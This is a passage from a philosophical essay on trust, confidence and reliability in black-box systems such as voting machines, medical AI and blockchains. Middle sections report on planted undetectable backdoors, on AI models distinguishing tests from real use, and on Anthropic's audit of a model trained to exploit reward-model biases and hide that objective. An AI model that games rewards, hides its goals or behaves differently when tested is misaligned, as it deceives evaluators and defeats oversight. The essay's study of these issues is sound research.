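Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one built from individual people and the other from regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model put the share of people infected 5–10% higher. Two models that agree are less likely to share an accidental flaw, although these two had the same starting conditions, so an error there could have affected both.

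Goldman's theory doesn't require a person to know that the process behind her belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too lenient for science. They argue that a researcher who relies on a verification method must be able to give reasons for thinking it works. Those reasons may need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they can't tell where the chain of reasons ends.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, extended the theory to medical AI and argued that more transparency is not always necessary. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026), Durán's latest statement of the theory, defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. A good record is only evidence of this propensity, so it isn't enough either. Durán sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator": technical performance,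 such as benchmarks, data handling and choice of architecture; how well the system incorporates established science and expert knowledge; and how the scientific community debates, replicates and accepts its results.

Durán's main example is Wu and Zhang's 2016 neural network, which classified people as criminals or non-criminals from their ID photographs. Wu and Zhang used more than 1,850 photographs and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network with random labels, accuracy dropped to 48%, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two groups of pictures. Durán still counts it as unreliable because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime.

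Someone who cares only about behaviour could reply that the test was bad. It showed that the network could sort one collection of photographs, which is very different from picking out criminals among strangers, so in Shen's terms the certificate was hardly relevant to the contract. I think this reply works, but nobody could have seen that the test was bad from the accuracy figure alone. It took some knowledge of crime and of how photographs get into such a collection.

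### Reliance without monitoring

Perhaps people who keep looking inside a system show that they don't trust it. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) build on a philosophical account in which trusting someone means relying on her with little or no monitoring. They call trust "paradigmatic" if the truster also believes that the other person is trustworthy and monitors her less for that reason.

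They describe four doctors who use a diagnostic system. One has used it many times, knows its typical errors and has stopped checking it. Her paradigmatic trust is justified. Another also thinks well of the system but keeps checking, because she knows that it makes mistakes a skilled doctor should catch. The third, an enthusiast, has stopped checking because his colleagues praised the system, so his trust is unjustified. The last doctor started a few days ago, has no opinion yet and checks everything.

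On this account, explanations increase a doctor's trust only if they justify her belief that the system is reliable and thereby lead her to monitor it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that they do either. Testers can establish reliability without explanations, and a doctor who studies the explanation of a diagnosis is monitoring the system. Explanations may have helped the developers remove errors, but after that only the improved performance matters for trust.

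They reach a different conclusion about patients, who have to rely on the doctor and the system together. Patients can trust AI partly because their doctors don't trust it completely. Suppose a dermatologist disagrees with a program about a skin lesion, and the program is usually more accurate than she is. She checks which parts of the image influenced the program most and finds that they are far from the lesion, which gives her a good reason to follow her own judgement. The explanation may have made the doctor and program more reliable as a pair, even though the program itself is no more reliable than before.

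This argument is entirely conceptual, as Ferrario and Loi acknowledge, and they call for experiments. Part of their disagreement with Pieters is also about the meaning of words. Their first doctor behaves just like someone with confidence in Luhmann's sense, since both rely on the system without giving it much thought. She differs only in how she came to rely on it, which was by studying its error patterns and discussing its internal logic with the engineers. Their best example of justified trust without monitoring is therefore a doctor who has learned something about how the system works internally.

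### What a clean record can show

How much a record can show is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can then look for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When the failure rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the 95% upper bound on p after n clean runs is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this length would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

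That result is useful, but it still allows for quite a few failures. A failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures in a million uses. A single failure during the test would have raised the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14% per election | 20 | Twenty uneventful elections |
| 0.1% per patient | 3,000 | A side effect in a drug trial |
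| 0.03% per run | 10,000 | A program tested on 10,000 cases |
| One in a million per vote | 3 million | Vote storage under the Dutch rules of 1997 |
| One in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | A flight control system |

The Dutch limit on errors in storing votes could be tested, since an institute can feed a machine 3 million artificial votes. But twenty good elections don't even rule out that one in ten will go wrong.

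The testing required for the last row is impractical. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing for that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running day and night would need 34 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the general point. It also covers running several separately written versions of a program and letting them vote. This would help enormously if the versions failed independently, but confirming that they do would again take an impossible amount of testing.

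Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), considered what an observer should believe about a system that has run without failing. Suppose she starts with no idea of the failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, and then sees t hours without a failure. Her probability that the system will survive another s hours should be t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, she should give it a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and only about one chance in a million of surviving the next billion.

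An observer who ends up nearly certain after a short test must therefore have had strong grounds for her belief before the test, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that even these grounds were usually strong enough, and thought engineers should avoid building systems that need this level of reliability from software.

For most systems, a good test record is enough. A program that sorts photographs can fail once in a thousand times without much harm. But Humphreys argued that a single error can be bad enough to make people stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, takes this objection seriously and gives the example of a face-recognition program with a flawless record that then places an innocent person at a crime scene. In such cases the user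 needs to know what kinds of error are possible, and a clean record contains no examples of them.

### When the tests miss the failure

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble later use. The first Ariane 5 rocket lost control about 37 seconds after launch in 1996, because its guidance software tried to fit a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked, but Ariane 5 flew a different path and the number grew too large. No number of clean Ariane 4 flights could have shown that the software would work on Ariane 5. A simulated Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault, and Durán notes that formal verification of the code would have found it too.

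A medical system that works in one country can similarly fail in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and Durán reports that it had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' judgement. Differences in local practice may partly explain this, but either way the hospitals could learn little from its American record about how it would fit their work.

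Security faults, as Pieters pointed out, can leave the outputs looking normal. Suppose somebody has changed a voting machine so that it alters the count only after a voter enters a secret 64-bit code. A tester who tried 10,000 of the roughly 18 billion billion possible codes at random would almost certainly see nothing wrong. She could correctly conclude from the rule of three that random inputs rarely cause a failure, but an attacker who knows the code doesn't choose inputs at random.

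Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) proved something similar for AI in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can build in a secret way to change its outputs, and no feasible amount of running the model will reveal it. Shen claims only that running a system is enough in principle, and such a backdoor would make it insufficient in practice. But Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that for some types of model, even someone who can see all the internals can't find the backdoor, so looking inside doesn't always solve the problem.

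A system can also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The cars kept their nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit during the test but exceeded it on the road. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities before release.

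The Volkswagen case also gives some support to testing, though. Researchers at West Virginia University didn't need the source code. They put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where one emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount. The software was also deterministic in the way Shen describes, with the steering wheel as one of its inputs. He could rightly say that the official testers had failed to vary the inputs that mattered, but they had no particular reason to think of the steering wheel. Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, later found the test-detecting logic in the cars' firmware, which showed both that the deception happened and how it worked.

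### An audit with different levels of access

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment that compares levels of access more directly. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases, and finally to hide the objective when asked about it. The model also began to exploit biases it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general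 objective and not just a set of specific behaviours.

Four teams had three days to investigate the model, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

This looks like good evidence against the view that running a system is enough, but the experiment was very small. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. That team also lacked both the model's parameters and its training data, which are a record of how the model was made and not part of its internals, so we can't tell from the result how much seeing the internals contributed. The successful teams used several methods, including searching the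 training data, analysing internal features, and trying to provoke revealing behaviour.

Later work has made the evidence less clear. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

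In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and compared the tools an auditing agent could use to find it. Tools for examining the internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only questioned the model from outside, especially ones that used another model to produce many varied prompts. The agent may have been bad at using the internal tools, since some that worked well on their own didn't help it much. Still, this is probably the best evidence Shen's side has from such audits, because it covers far more models than the first experiment. In all of these studies, however, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves and could check the answer, which an auditor of an ordinary system cannot do.

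### Whether the reliabilist reply lets inspection back in

A reliabilist can accept most of these limits. She never claimed that a clean record was enough, and she also counts validation, expert knowledge and how people built the system as evidence. Tests that didn't resemble later use were poor validation, and if nobody looked for a backdoor, an important indicator was missing. On this reply, Ariane 5 and Volkswagen are cases of weak evidence for reliability and don't refute the theory.

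The reply is fair, but some of this evidence comes from looking inside the system. Nobody can formally verify a program without its code or a precise model of it, and an expert can't judge the choice of architecture without knowing what the architecture is. Durán calls these indicators "external" to the algorithm, meaning that they don't justify an output by tracing how the algorithm arrived at it. The distinction is reasonable, because a doctor may have good grounds to believe a diagnosis if engineers checked the program thoroughly, even if nobody can say why it gave that diagnosis. But the engineers still looked inside the program to check it.

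Shen's argument has the same feature. Some of his behaviour certificates come from a system's design and training, such as a proof that a certain architecture ignores the order of its inputs. He allows these at level 2, where the person supposedly can't see inside the system. But a user who knows the architecture and training method knows quite a lot about how the system works, so it is only partly a black box to them.

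Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism can't fully avoid the demand for transparency. Their example is a robot that police might send into a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen may show "door, 100%", which a beginner could take as certain, while someone who knows the system's limitations would be more careful. The same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. They conclude that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together, and that most users will have to depend on certification by others.

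They also point out that the theory gives no threshold for calling a process reliable. Being right more often than wrong is not enough for a robot in a bomb laboratory. They think the threshold should depend on what is morally at stake. That seems right, but somebody then has to decide how much error is acceptable, which test results can't settle.

I find a narrower claim convincing. A good record can give people enough reason to rely on a system they have never looked inside if failures are fairly frequent and easy to recognize, the tests resemble later use, and nobody is trying to cheat. Many diagnostic programs could meet these conditions if hospitals kept checking the results. A voting machine does not meet them, because somebody may want to cheat and a wrong total can look like a correct one.

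For such a machine, a reliabilist would need other indicators, such as TNO's examination of the Dutch source code. But Durán and Formanek also require reasons to think such an examination is reliable, and voters could get none from TNO's unpublished reports.

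## The view that inspection gives confidence and that trust is owed to people

Suppose TNO had published its reports on the Dutch voting machines, along with the source code, and every reader had found the machines sound. Pieters would say that these readers had given up their confidence and could now trust the machines. Some sociologists use the two words almost the other way round, and would say that the readers have more confidence and need less trust because they now know what to expect. Many philosophers would add that nobody could ever have trusted the machines, because we can only trust people.

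### Confidence as knowing what to expect

The sociologist Seligman (2001) starts *Trust and the Changing Terms of Social Solidarity* with a saying he attributes to Lenin, that trust is good but control is much better. By his definition, people have confidence when they know what to expect, and need trust to keep dealing with each other when they don't.

One source of this knowledge is the threat of sanctions. The philosopher Annette Baier wrote that she trusted her plumber to do the job properly. Seligman replies that she had confidence in him rather than trust, since she could refuse to pay, warn her neighbours or complain to the Better Business Bureau, and the plumber knew it. If she rushed off to a meeting and left her baby with him until her husband came home, she would be trusting him. Another source is familiarity. Seligman can predict what John will do because John grew up playing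 the same street game and learned the same codes of conduct.

Luhmann would also have called leaving the baby a case of trust, and his own example was hiring a babysitter. He and Seligman differ over people who know a lot. Confidence in Seligman's sense requires grounds for a prediction, but someone can have confidence in Luhmann's sense while knowing nothing about the system, because she doesn't think about its failing.

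The British sociologist Anthony Giddens also ties trust to missing knowledge. In a 1990 passage quoted in *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020), he writes that there would be "no need to trust anyone whose activities were continually visible" and whose thoughts were transparent, or any system that people fully understood. He separates trust from confidence less sharply than Seligman does, because he defines trust as a type of confidence that rests on faith in somebody's honesty or in technical principles. People show this kind of trust when they live in a house without knowing how the architect worked out that it would stand up.

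If Giddens is right, opening a system completely would remove the need for trust. But hardly any user can fully understand one. De Filippi and colleagues note that even a perfectly transparent system may be too complex for one person to analyse, and that she might sensibly trust the people behind it instead. So opening a system reduces the need for Giddens's kind of trust only as far as the user can understand what she sees.

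### The blockchain as a confidence machine

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in common, so no bank or other central office has to keep it. Bitcoin, the best-known example, has public code. Its supporters call it "trustless", and their motto is "Don't trust, verify". De Filippi and colleagues think "trustless" describes only what the technology does without. They argue that it produces confidence, meaning an assured expectation based on experience or evidence.

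They argue that anyone who understands a program can in theory predict its output for any input. When they wrote, a person who had read Bitcoin's rules could predict that the network would create 12.5 new bitcoins about every ten minutes, without relying on a central bank to restrain itself. She could also keep a copy of the whole record and check every transaction in it. The mathematics of the encryption adds further confidence, as do the payments that give miners, who run the computers that add new transactions, a reason to follow the rules.

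Pieters and De Filippi and colleagues describe the same person, though their claims look opposed. For Pieters, opening a system gives up confidence and makes trust possible, while for De Filippi and colleagues it creates confidence and makes trust less necessary. The person they describe has studied the system, knows roughly how it behaves, and has decided to use it instead of a bank. In Luhmann's terms she trusts it, because she has considered an alternative and would have herself to blame if it failed. A blockchain user who has confidence in Luhmann's sense has never examined the system. De Filippi (2022) observes that most people don't understand the technology and blindly "trust" it to be trustless.

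De Filippi and colleagues believe that people who use open code still have to rely on other people. The largest exchanges and mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing power) have a lot of influence over a network, and a few core developers decide which changes to accept into the code. In September 2019, the three largest Bitcoin pools controlled nearly half of the network's computing power.

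Users can't learn from Bitcoin's code how the people who run the network will act, as an incident in 2013 showed. Two versions of the software produced incompatible records of transactions, which split the network. The largest mining pools agreed to return to the older version, giving its record enough computing power to win. De Filippi and colleagues point out that this was in effect a "51% attack", in which whoever controls most of the computing power overrides everyone else, although here the pools used it to repair the split. A careful reader of both versions could have worked out which transactions each would accept, but not which version the pools would support.

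De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers extend the point to the history of the web in *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (2025). In their account, large platforms offered to solve the problem of trust between strangers by becoming an authority everyone trusted, and blockchains later offered technical guarantees instead. Each solution brought new risks and moved the problem somewhere else. They also describe trust as interpersonal and confidence as an attitude to systems, and credit the distinction to Luhmann. But Luhmann's own test was whether a person considers alternatives, and by that test someone can trust an investment.

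### Why security engineers want less trust

Security engineers generally regard trust as a weakness and want as few "trusted" components as possible. Only people who share that view would hear "trustless" as praise. Pieters quotes the cryptographer Matt Blaze, who said at a workshop in 2000, "I trust something if it's allowed to violate my security". Blaze added that he was terribly confused by colleagues who had begun to talk about maximizing trust.

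Pieters's 2006 paper distinguished "bad trust", which people give because they have to, from "good trust", which they give because they want to. He traced them to two ideas of security, modelled on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of interference, and positive freedom, the opportunity to pursue one's own goals. Negative security is the absence of anything insecure, so an engineer who aims for it will see every dependence as a possible vulnerability and try to remove it. Positive security is the opportunity to enter into meaningful relations of trust, which makes trust a precondition rather than a defect.

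Evans and Paul recommended letting voters check the machine's record of their votes. Blaze would say that voters then need less trust in the software, and Seligman would presumably say that they have more confidence. Both would probably welcome the change.

In *Verifiability of Electronic Voting*, Pieters reports that computer scientists claim a provably secure voting system would not need anyone's trust. In practice, a proof removes the need for trust only for people who can follow it, and everyone else still depends on the mathematicians.

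### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers who write about trust usually start from a different contrast, between trust and mere reliance. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, traces it to Baier's work in the 1980s. Suppose a colleague walks past your office every day at five to twelve, and you start using this as your signal to leave for class. If she doesn't come one day, you may be late and disappointed, but you can't reasonably complain. If she had promised to knock on your door and forgot, you could feel betrayed. Baier says you merely relied on her in the first case but trusted her in the second. She thinks we can rely on objects but not trust them.

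Later philosophers kept this test and disagreed about what makes betrayal possible:

- For Baier, the person who trusts assumes that the other has goodwill towards her.
- For Karen Jones, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to do what that person is counting on.
- For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone is to believe that she has made a commitment and to rely on her to keep it.

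Onora O'Neill argued against Baier that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill. Hawley's account fits this case, because a doctor has taken on commitments whether or not she likes her patients. But a voting machine has no goodwill, can't treat anyone's dependence as a reason, and has promised nothing. On all of these accounts, voters can only rely on it, whether it is open or closed.

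Mark Ryan applied this reasoning to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), a response to the guidelines for "trustworthy AI" published by a European Commission expert group. Ryan grants that AI can satisfy "rational" accounts of trust, on which a person predicts that something will perform well, but he says this is only reliance. He argues that AI fails the accounts that require a motive or an obligation, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. He also worries that calling a system trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and use it.

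The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on his definition, since we could call a bridge trustworthy and still prosecute the engineer if it collapsed. If the definition is right, it counts against Pieters only if he meant trust in the philosophers' sense. He explicitly used Luhmann's sense, which requires a choice and a perceived risk but not the possibility of betrayal.

In *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?* (2010), Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes looked for a middle position. They considered the most promising candidates for trust, which were intelligent systems that interact with their users and large systems of people and machines. They concluded that accounts of trust based on motives don't straightforwardly apply to either. Accounts based on rational choice do apply, but they add nothing in principle to what engineers already call reliability.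 So a technology could be called trustworthy, but the word would have to mean something quite different from what it means when applied to a friend.

A system that includes people is the harder case. The Dutch voting system included officials, a manufacturer and a testing institute, all of whom had made commitments they could break. Even on Hawley's account, a voter who learned that TNO had ignored a fault could feel betrayed by TNO. This black box, in Latour's sense, therefore always contained somebody for the voter to trust, although she couldn't see who it was.

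### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen disagrees that we can trust only agents. Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and people who have been through an earthquake say they no longer trust the ground. He takes these expressions literally. In his sense, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable.

Nguyen's example is walking. On a pavement, we think about other things and pay no attention to the ground, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes, we test each step. We rely on the ground in both places, because we have nothing else to stand on, but we trust it only on the pavement. If the mud gives way, we are glumly disappointed, whereas the shock of a pavement collapsing would be much more like betrayal. His explanation is that we use trust to make outside things part of our own functioning, so a failing rope can betray us as a failing memory can.

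One reply, which Nguyen attributes to Sanford Goldberg, is that someone who feels betrayed by her phone is really angry with the company that made it. Nguyen answers that a climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, not what its manufacturer intended. He adds that the people who build machine-learning systems often don't understand how they work, so we can't always trace our trust in a system back to a designer who understood it. He doesn't want to replace the other accounts, and thinks that trust in agents and the unquestioning attitude are separate forms of trust that often occur together. Coliva (2025) also extends trust to objects in *Hinge trust*, which describes a basic trust in our senses, in objects and in our surroundings that comes before we can form any justified beliefs.

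Nguyen's trust is very close to Luhmann's confidence. Both consist in not thinking about failure, and both suit people with too much to think about. The Dutch voter who pressed her button without a second thought trusted the machine in Nguyen's sense and had confidence in it in Luhmann's. If the walker in the muddy field had looked at the holes, considered going round by the road and decided to cross anyway, Luhmann would say she trusted the ground, and Nguyen would say she relied on it without trusting it.

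The two attitudes aren't quite the same, though. Nguyen's kind of trust can follow deliberation, so a climber may inspect a rope, choose it over another, and then climb without thinking about it. In Luhmann's terms, she trusts the rope because she made a choice she could regret, although once she stops thinking about it she behaves like someone who has confidence. Pieters's account also allows for this, since he expects an opened system to close again once people are satisfied with it.

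Nguyen's argument also suggests that people can inspect too much. A climber who checked the rope at every metre would climb badly. If users need to be able to stop asking questions, an open system helps them mainly by letting them ask when they have a reason to, and its success should not be judged by how many of them keep inspecting it.

### Which disagreements are about words

The table applies four of these usages to four cases. All but the plumber are invented, so the classifications are inferences from the authors' definitions.

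| Case | Luhmann | Seligman | Baier | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voter uses the only machine in town and never thinks of its failing | Confidence | Confidence, if she has grounds for her expectation | Reliance | Trust |
| A programmer studies a machine's code, compares it with paper and chooses the machine | Trust | Confidence | Reliance | Reliance, until she stops checking |
| A voter who knows nothing about the machine sees that it may fail and chooses it over paper | Trust | Trust, at least in the people behind it | Reliance | Reliance, while she keeps worrying |
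| A mother leaves her baby with a plumber she hardly knows | Trust | Trust | Trust | Trust, once she stops worrying |

The programmer is the kind of user that Pieters hopes to create by opening a system. Luhmann and Seligman have opposite words for her attitude, but they could otherwise agree that she knows how the machine works, has seen its risks and has made a choice. So "a closed system can gain only confidence" and "an open system is a confidence machine" don't contradict each other. *A theoretical framework for understanding trust and distrust in internet voting* attributes some of the confusion in its field to academics adopting a loosely defined everyday word, and much of the dispute described so far seems to have the same cause.

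This view still raises a factual question about whether opening a system makes its users depend less on other people or only on different people. The Bitcoin split suggests that it can do both. Users stopped depending on a central bank and began to depend on mining pools that most of them had never heard of.

The philosophers' contrast also draws attention to accountability, which Luhmann's vocabulary tends to obscure. His test is whether the user would blame herself, and it gives little guidance on whom she would be entitled to blame. When someone breaks a commitment, the people she let down have a claim against her for an explanation, an apology or damages. They have no such claim against a machine. A voting system could therefore be completely open and still leave nobody accountable for a false result, or it could be closed but have an official who must resign if the count is wrong.

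The remaining disagreement is about people who can't inspect the code. Pieters's argument works best for programmers, who can evaluate what they read. Most voters aren't programmers, and publishing the code doesn't obviously give them more reason to trust the machine.

### Openness for people who cannot inspect

In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher O'Neill doubted that transparency would restore trust in public institutions. She observed that institutions had become much more open, but people did not seem to trust them more. Transparency removes secrecy, but she thought deception did more to damage trust, and an open institution can still deceive. It can publish so much that nobody can sort the true from the false. People may also write less honestly when they know their words will become public, as when an employer gives a bland reference because the candidate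 will read it.

A voting machine company could deceive people in this way by publishing the full code of one version of its program and installing another. Voters who read the published code would learn a lot about that version but not about the one running on the machines.

O'Neill wanted people to trust those who deserve it and withhold trust from the rest, rather than simply to trust more. They do this well by asking questions, listening to the answers and seeing whether the claims hold up over time. Pieters partly agrees with her. His explanation trees also consist of questions and follow-up questions, and he agreed that a member of the public can do nothing with the source code. Her objection is strong against institutions that publish a mass of documents and consider the matter closed, but much weaker against a designer who can answer questions.

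But few voters will ever question a designer. They depend on the balance Pieters wanted between expert trust and public confidence, a balance he thought automation made more important. Luhmann had already observed that in a society of specialists each person understands only a small part of what she depends on, so she needs a lot of confidence, and maintaining it requires rigid procedures. Pieters regarded computer programs as the next step after such procedures. Unless experts keep examining the programs, the public's confidence will no longer reflect anyone's assessment of the risks.

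The balance works only if the public's confidence falls when the experts' trust does. By this standard, the Dutch arrangement was defective even while the machines worked, because TNO could have changed its mind about them without any voter noticing. Voters also need a way to tell good experts from bad ones. Giddens thought people form their opinion of an institution largely at its "access points", where they meet its representatives. At a polling station, the representative is an official with a list of names, who may be friendly and careful but know nothing about the software.

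Pieters objected to the usual division of labour in which engineers make a system secure and a communications department then persuades the public that it is. His reason was that experts, too, have only perceptions of a system's security. This makes his view difficult to combine with O'Neill's, because if all security is perceived, it is hard to say what would make trust well placed. He could answer that some people have better tools than others, and that trust is badly placed if better tools would have revealed the fault. That answer is good enough for most purposes, although it seems to partly restore the idea of "actual" security.

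The balance also leaves ordinary voters in a passive role. Germany's constitutional court later rejected this for voting computers and required that citizens be able to check the essential steps without expert knowledge.

### What Estonian voters rely on

If Giddens is right that people use trust to make up for missing knowledge, those who know little about a technology should rely on trust more than those who know a lot. Romanov, Duenas Cid and Solvak (2025), in *I Know, Therefore, I Trust?*, tested this in Estonia, which has had internet voting since 2005. They combined surveys taken after the 2021 local and 2023 parliamentary elections. Their models included 1,155 voters, after they excluded people who hadn't voted or had skipped a question.

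They wanted to predict which voters had voted online. To measure confidence, they asked people how sure they were, from 0 to 10, that the system had counted everyone's digital votes correctly. They used similar scales for trust in the government, trust in internet voting and opinions of how well internet voting had worked, and divided each scale into low (0–5) and high (6–10). To measure knowledge, they asked people to rate their own computer skills. They expected confidence to matter most among people with high skills, and the other three attitudes among people with low skills.

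Their model gives these probabilities that a voter used the internet:

| Self-rated computer skill | Not confident | Confident | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | 36% | 14 points |
| Medium | 46% | 56% | 10 points |
| High | 41% | 69% | 28 points |

Romanov and colleagues conclude that confidence is the decisive factor for people with high skills. The gap of 28 points looks large, but the extra effect of confidence in this group is significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence. The extra effect also depends on how we compare the groups, because in relative terms a lack of confidence goes with about a 40% lower probability of voting online in both the high-skill and low-skill groups. And for the highly skilled, a good opinion of how internet voting had worked predicted online voting about as well as confidence did, so "decisive" seems too strong.

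The statistics have a further weakness. Romanov and colleagues adjusted their margins of error for the possibility that voters in the same election resemble one another, but that adjustment needs many elections to be reliable, and they had only two. One of their main estimates had a standard error of 0.00, which is hard to believe with about a thousand respondents.

The results did not support their second expectation. Trust in internet voting and a good opinion of its performance were associated with voting online overall, but not especially among people with low skills. Trust in the government made a clear difference only among people with high skills. This counts somewhat against the idea that people replace knowledge with trust in institutions, although the estimates for the low-skilled group are too imprecise to rule it out.

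The study's questions make it difficult to apply to the argument about black boxes. Someone can be very good with computers without knowing how Estonia encrypts its votes, so the skilled voters hadn't necessarily seen any of the system's workings. Romanov and colleagues list the reliance on single, self-rated questions among the study's limitations. They use "confidence" to mean a belief that the count was right, which is compatible with both confidence and trust in Luhmann's sense. Every Estonian who voted online could have used paper instead. Those who thought about this and chose the internet were trusting the system in his sense, but the survey had no question about whether they had thought about it.

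The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. People may vote online because they are confident, or they may become confident because they have voted online several times without problems.

Estonians can also use an app to check that the system recorded their vote as they cast it, though only about 4% do. This check is about as close as most voters will come to inspecting the system. Romanov and colleagues left the app out of their analysis because they could not tell whether people use it out of distrust or to strengthen trust they already have.

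## Whether trust needs an open system or a free choice

Few of Estonia's online voters check how the system recorded their vote, but all of them could have voted on paper. If a free choice is enough for trust, almost all of them could trust the system without ever having looked into it, but hardly any could if trust also requires seeing how the system works. Pieters thinks trust does require this, although he takes his definition of trust from Luhmann, whose examples suggest otherwise.

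### The used car and the babysitter

Luhmann gives the examples of a used car and a babysitter, either of which can turn out to be a "lemon". Few buyers take the engine apart, and nobody can inspect a babysitter's intentions. These are still cases of trust, because the buyer and the parents could avoid the risk by giving up the car or the evening out.

Looking under the bonnet would help a car buyer choose well, but if she knows the car may be bad and buys it anyway, she already trusts it.

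Inspection might reduce the need for trust, since Luhmann thinks calculation is enough when the risk is small. A buyer whose mechanic had checked every part of the car would need little trust, as would parents who watched the babysitter on camera all evening.

Voting machines are less familiar than cars and babysitters, so people may need someone to tell them how one can go wrong. But a newspaper report about a fault could do that without letting them see inside the machine.

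### What people need to see in order to compare

Pieters's argument that trust based on choice requires an open system assumes that people can compare alternatives only if they can see the inner properties of each. He uses this assumption to explain why Dutch critics of voting machines succeeded, but whether it holds depends on which property people are comparing.

People can judge how fast a vote-counting system is without seeing its source code. In May 2007, several English local authorities tried counting votes electronically, and anyone waiting for the results could see that some of the counts went badly. Breckland and Stratford gave up and counted by hand, according to the *May 2007 Election Report* by the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group that sent accredited observers.

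Results can also show whether a system is accurate, but only if there is an independent figure to compare them with. In one Breckland ward, a manual count found 56.1% more district council votes than the electronic count had. If the manual count was right, the electronic one had missed more than a third of the votes. The discrepancy came to light because an election agent insisted on a recount and there were paper ballots to recount. This was the only ward in England that officials counted both ways, so the accuracy of the electronic totals elsewhere is unknown. The recount exposed the error even though the software was closed, which suggests that voters who care about accuracy need a second record of the votes more than an open machine.

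Secrecy is different, because the totals look the same whether or not somebody has been reading the ballots, even when the ballots are paper. Pieters and van Haren (2007) report in *E-Voting Discourses in the UK and the Netherlands* that British ballots carried a sequence number that allowed officials to trace a vote to the voter under a court order. A voter could not have learned this from election results. To compare the secrecy of paper and machine voting, she would need an explanation of both.

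Results don't show whether a system can resist attack, either. *UK's Electoral Commission nixes online voting*, an iTnews article, quotes the Commission's finding that nobody had reported a significant security incident in the 2007 internet and telephone voting trials. The Commission called this "fortuitous", because the organizers had left little time, documented the systems poorly and tested them too little. Yet two thirds of the people who had tried internet voting wanted it extended nationwide. They could judge its ease of use without being able to see the risk. This is good evidence for Pieters's premise, at least for security.

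Some security weaknesses are visible from outside, though. Peter Facey, one of the sixteen experts Pieters and van Haren interviewed, said that anyone could walk into his polling station, claim to be him and receive a ballot paper. Any voter could have discovered this weakness by noticing that nobody asked her for identification, but she could not have established that the system had no others.

The premise is therefore reasonable for secrecy and security, where much of the evidence lies inside the system. But people can also choose without making the comparison. Suppose a voter thinks, "I can't tell how safe this is, but I can't get to the polling station." She is accepting a risk of unknown size for an advantage she understands, much like the buyer of the used car. Luhmann would call this trust, while Pieters might say that she hasn't assessed the risks well enough. They seem to disagree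 about whether her trust has good grounds, and seeing inside the system would improve those grounds.

### Four combinations of choice and openness

A system can show its users how it works without offering them a choice, and the reverse is also possible. The compulsory system in the table is a hypothetical example adapted from Pieters's remark about identity cards that everyone has to carry. The other examples are real.

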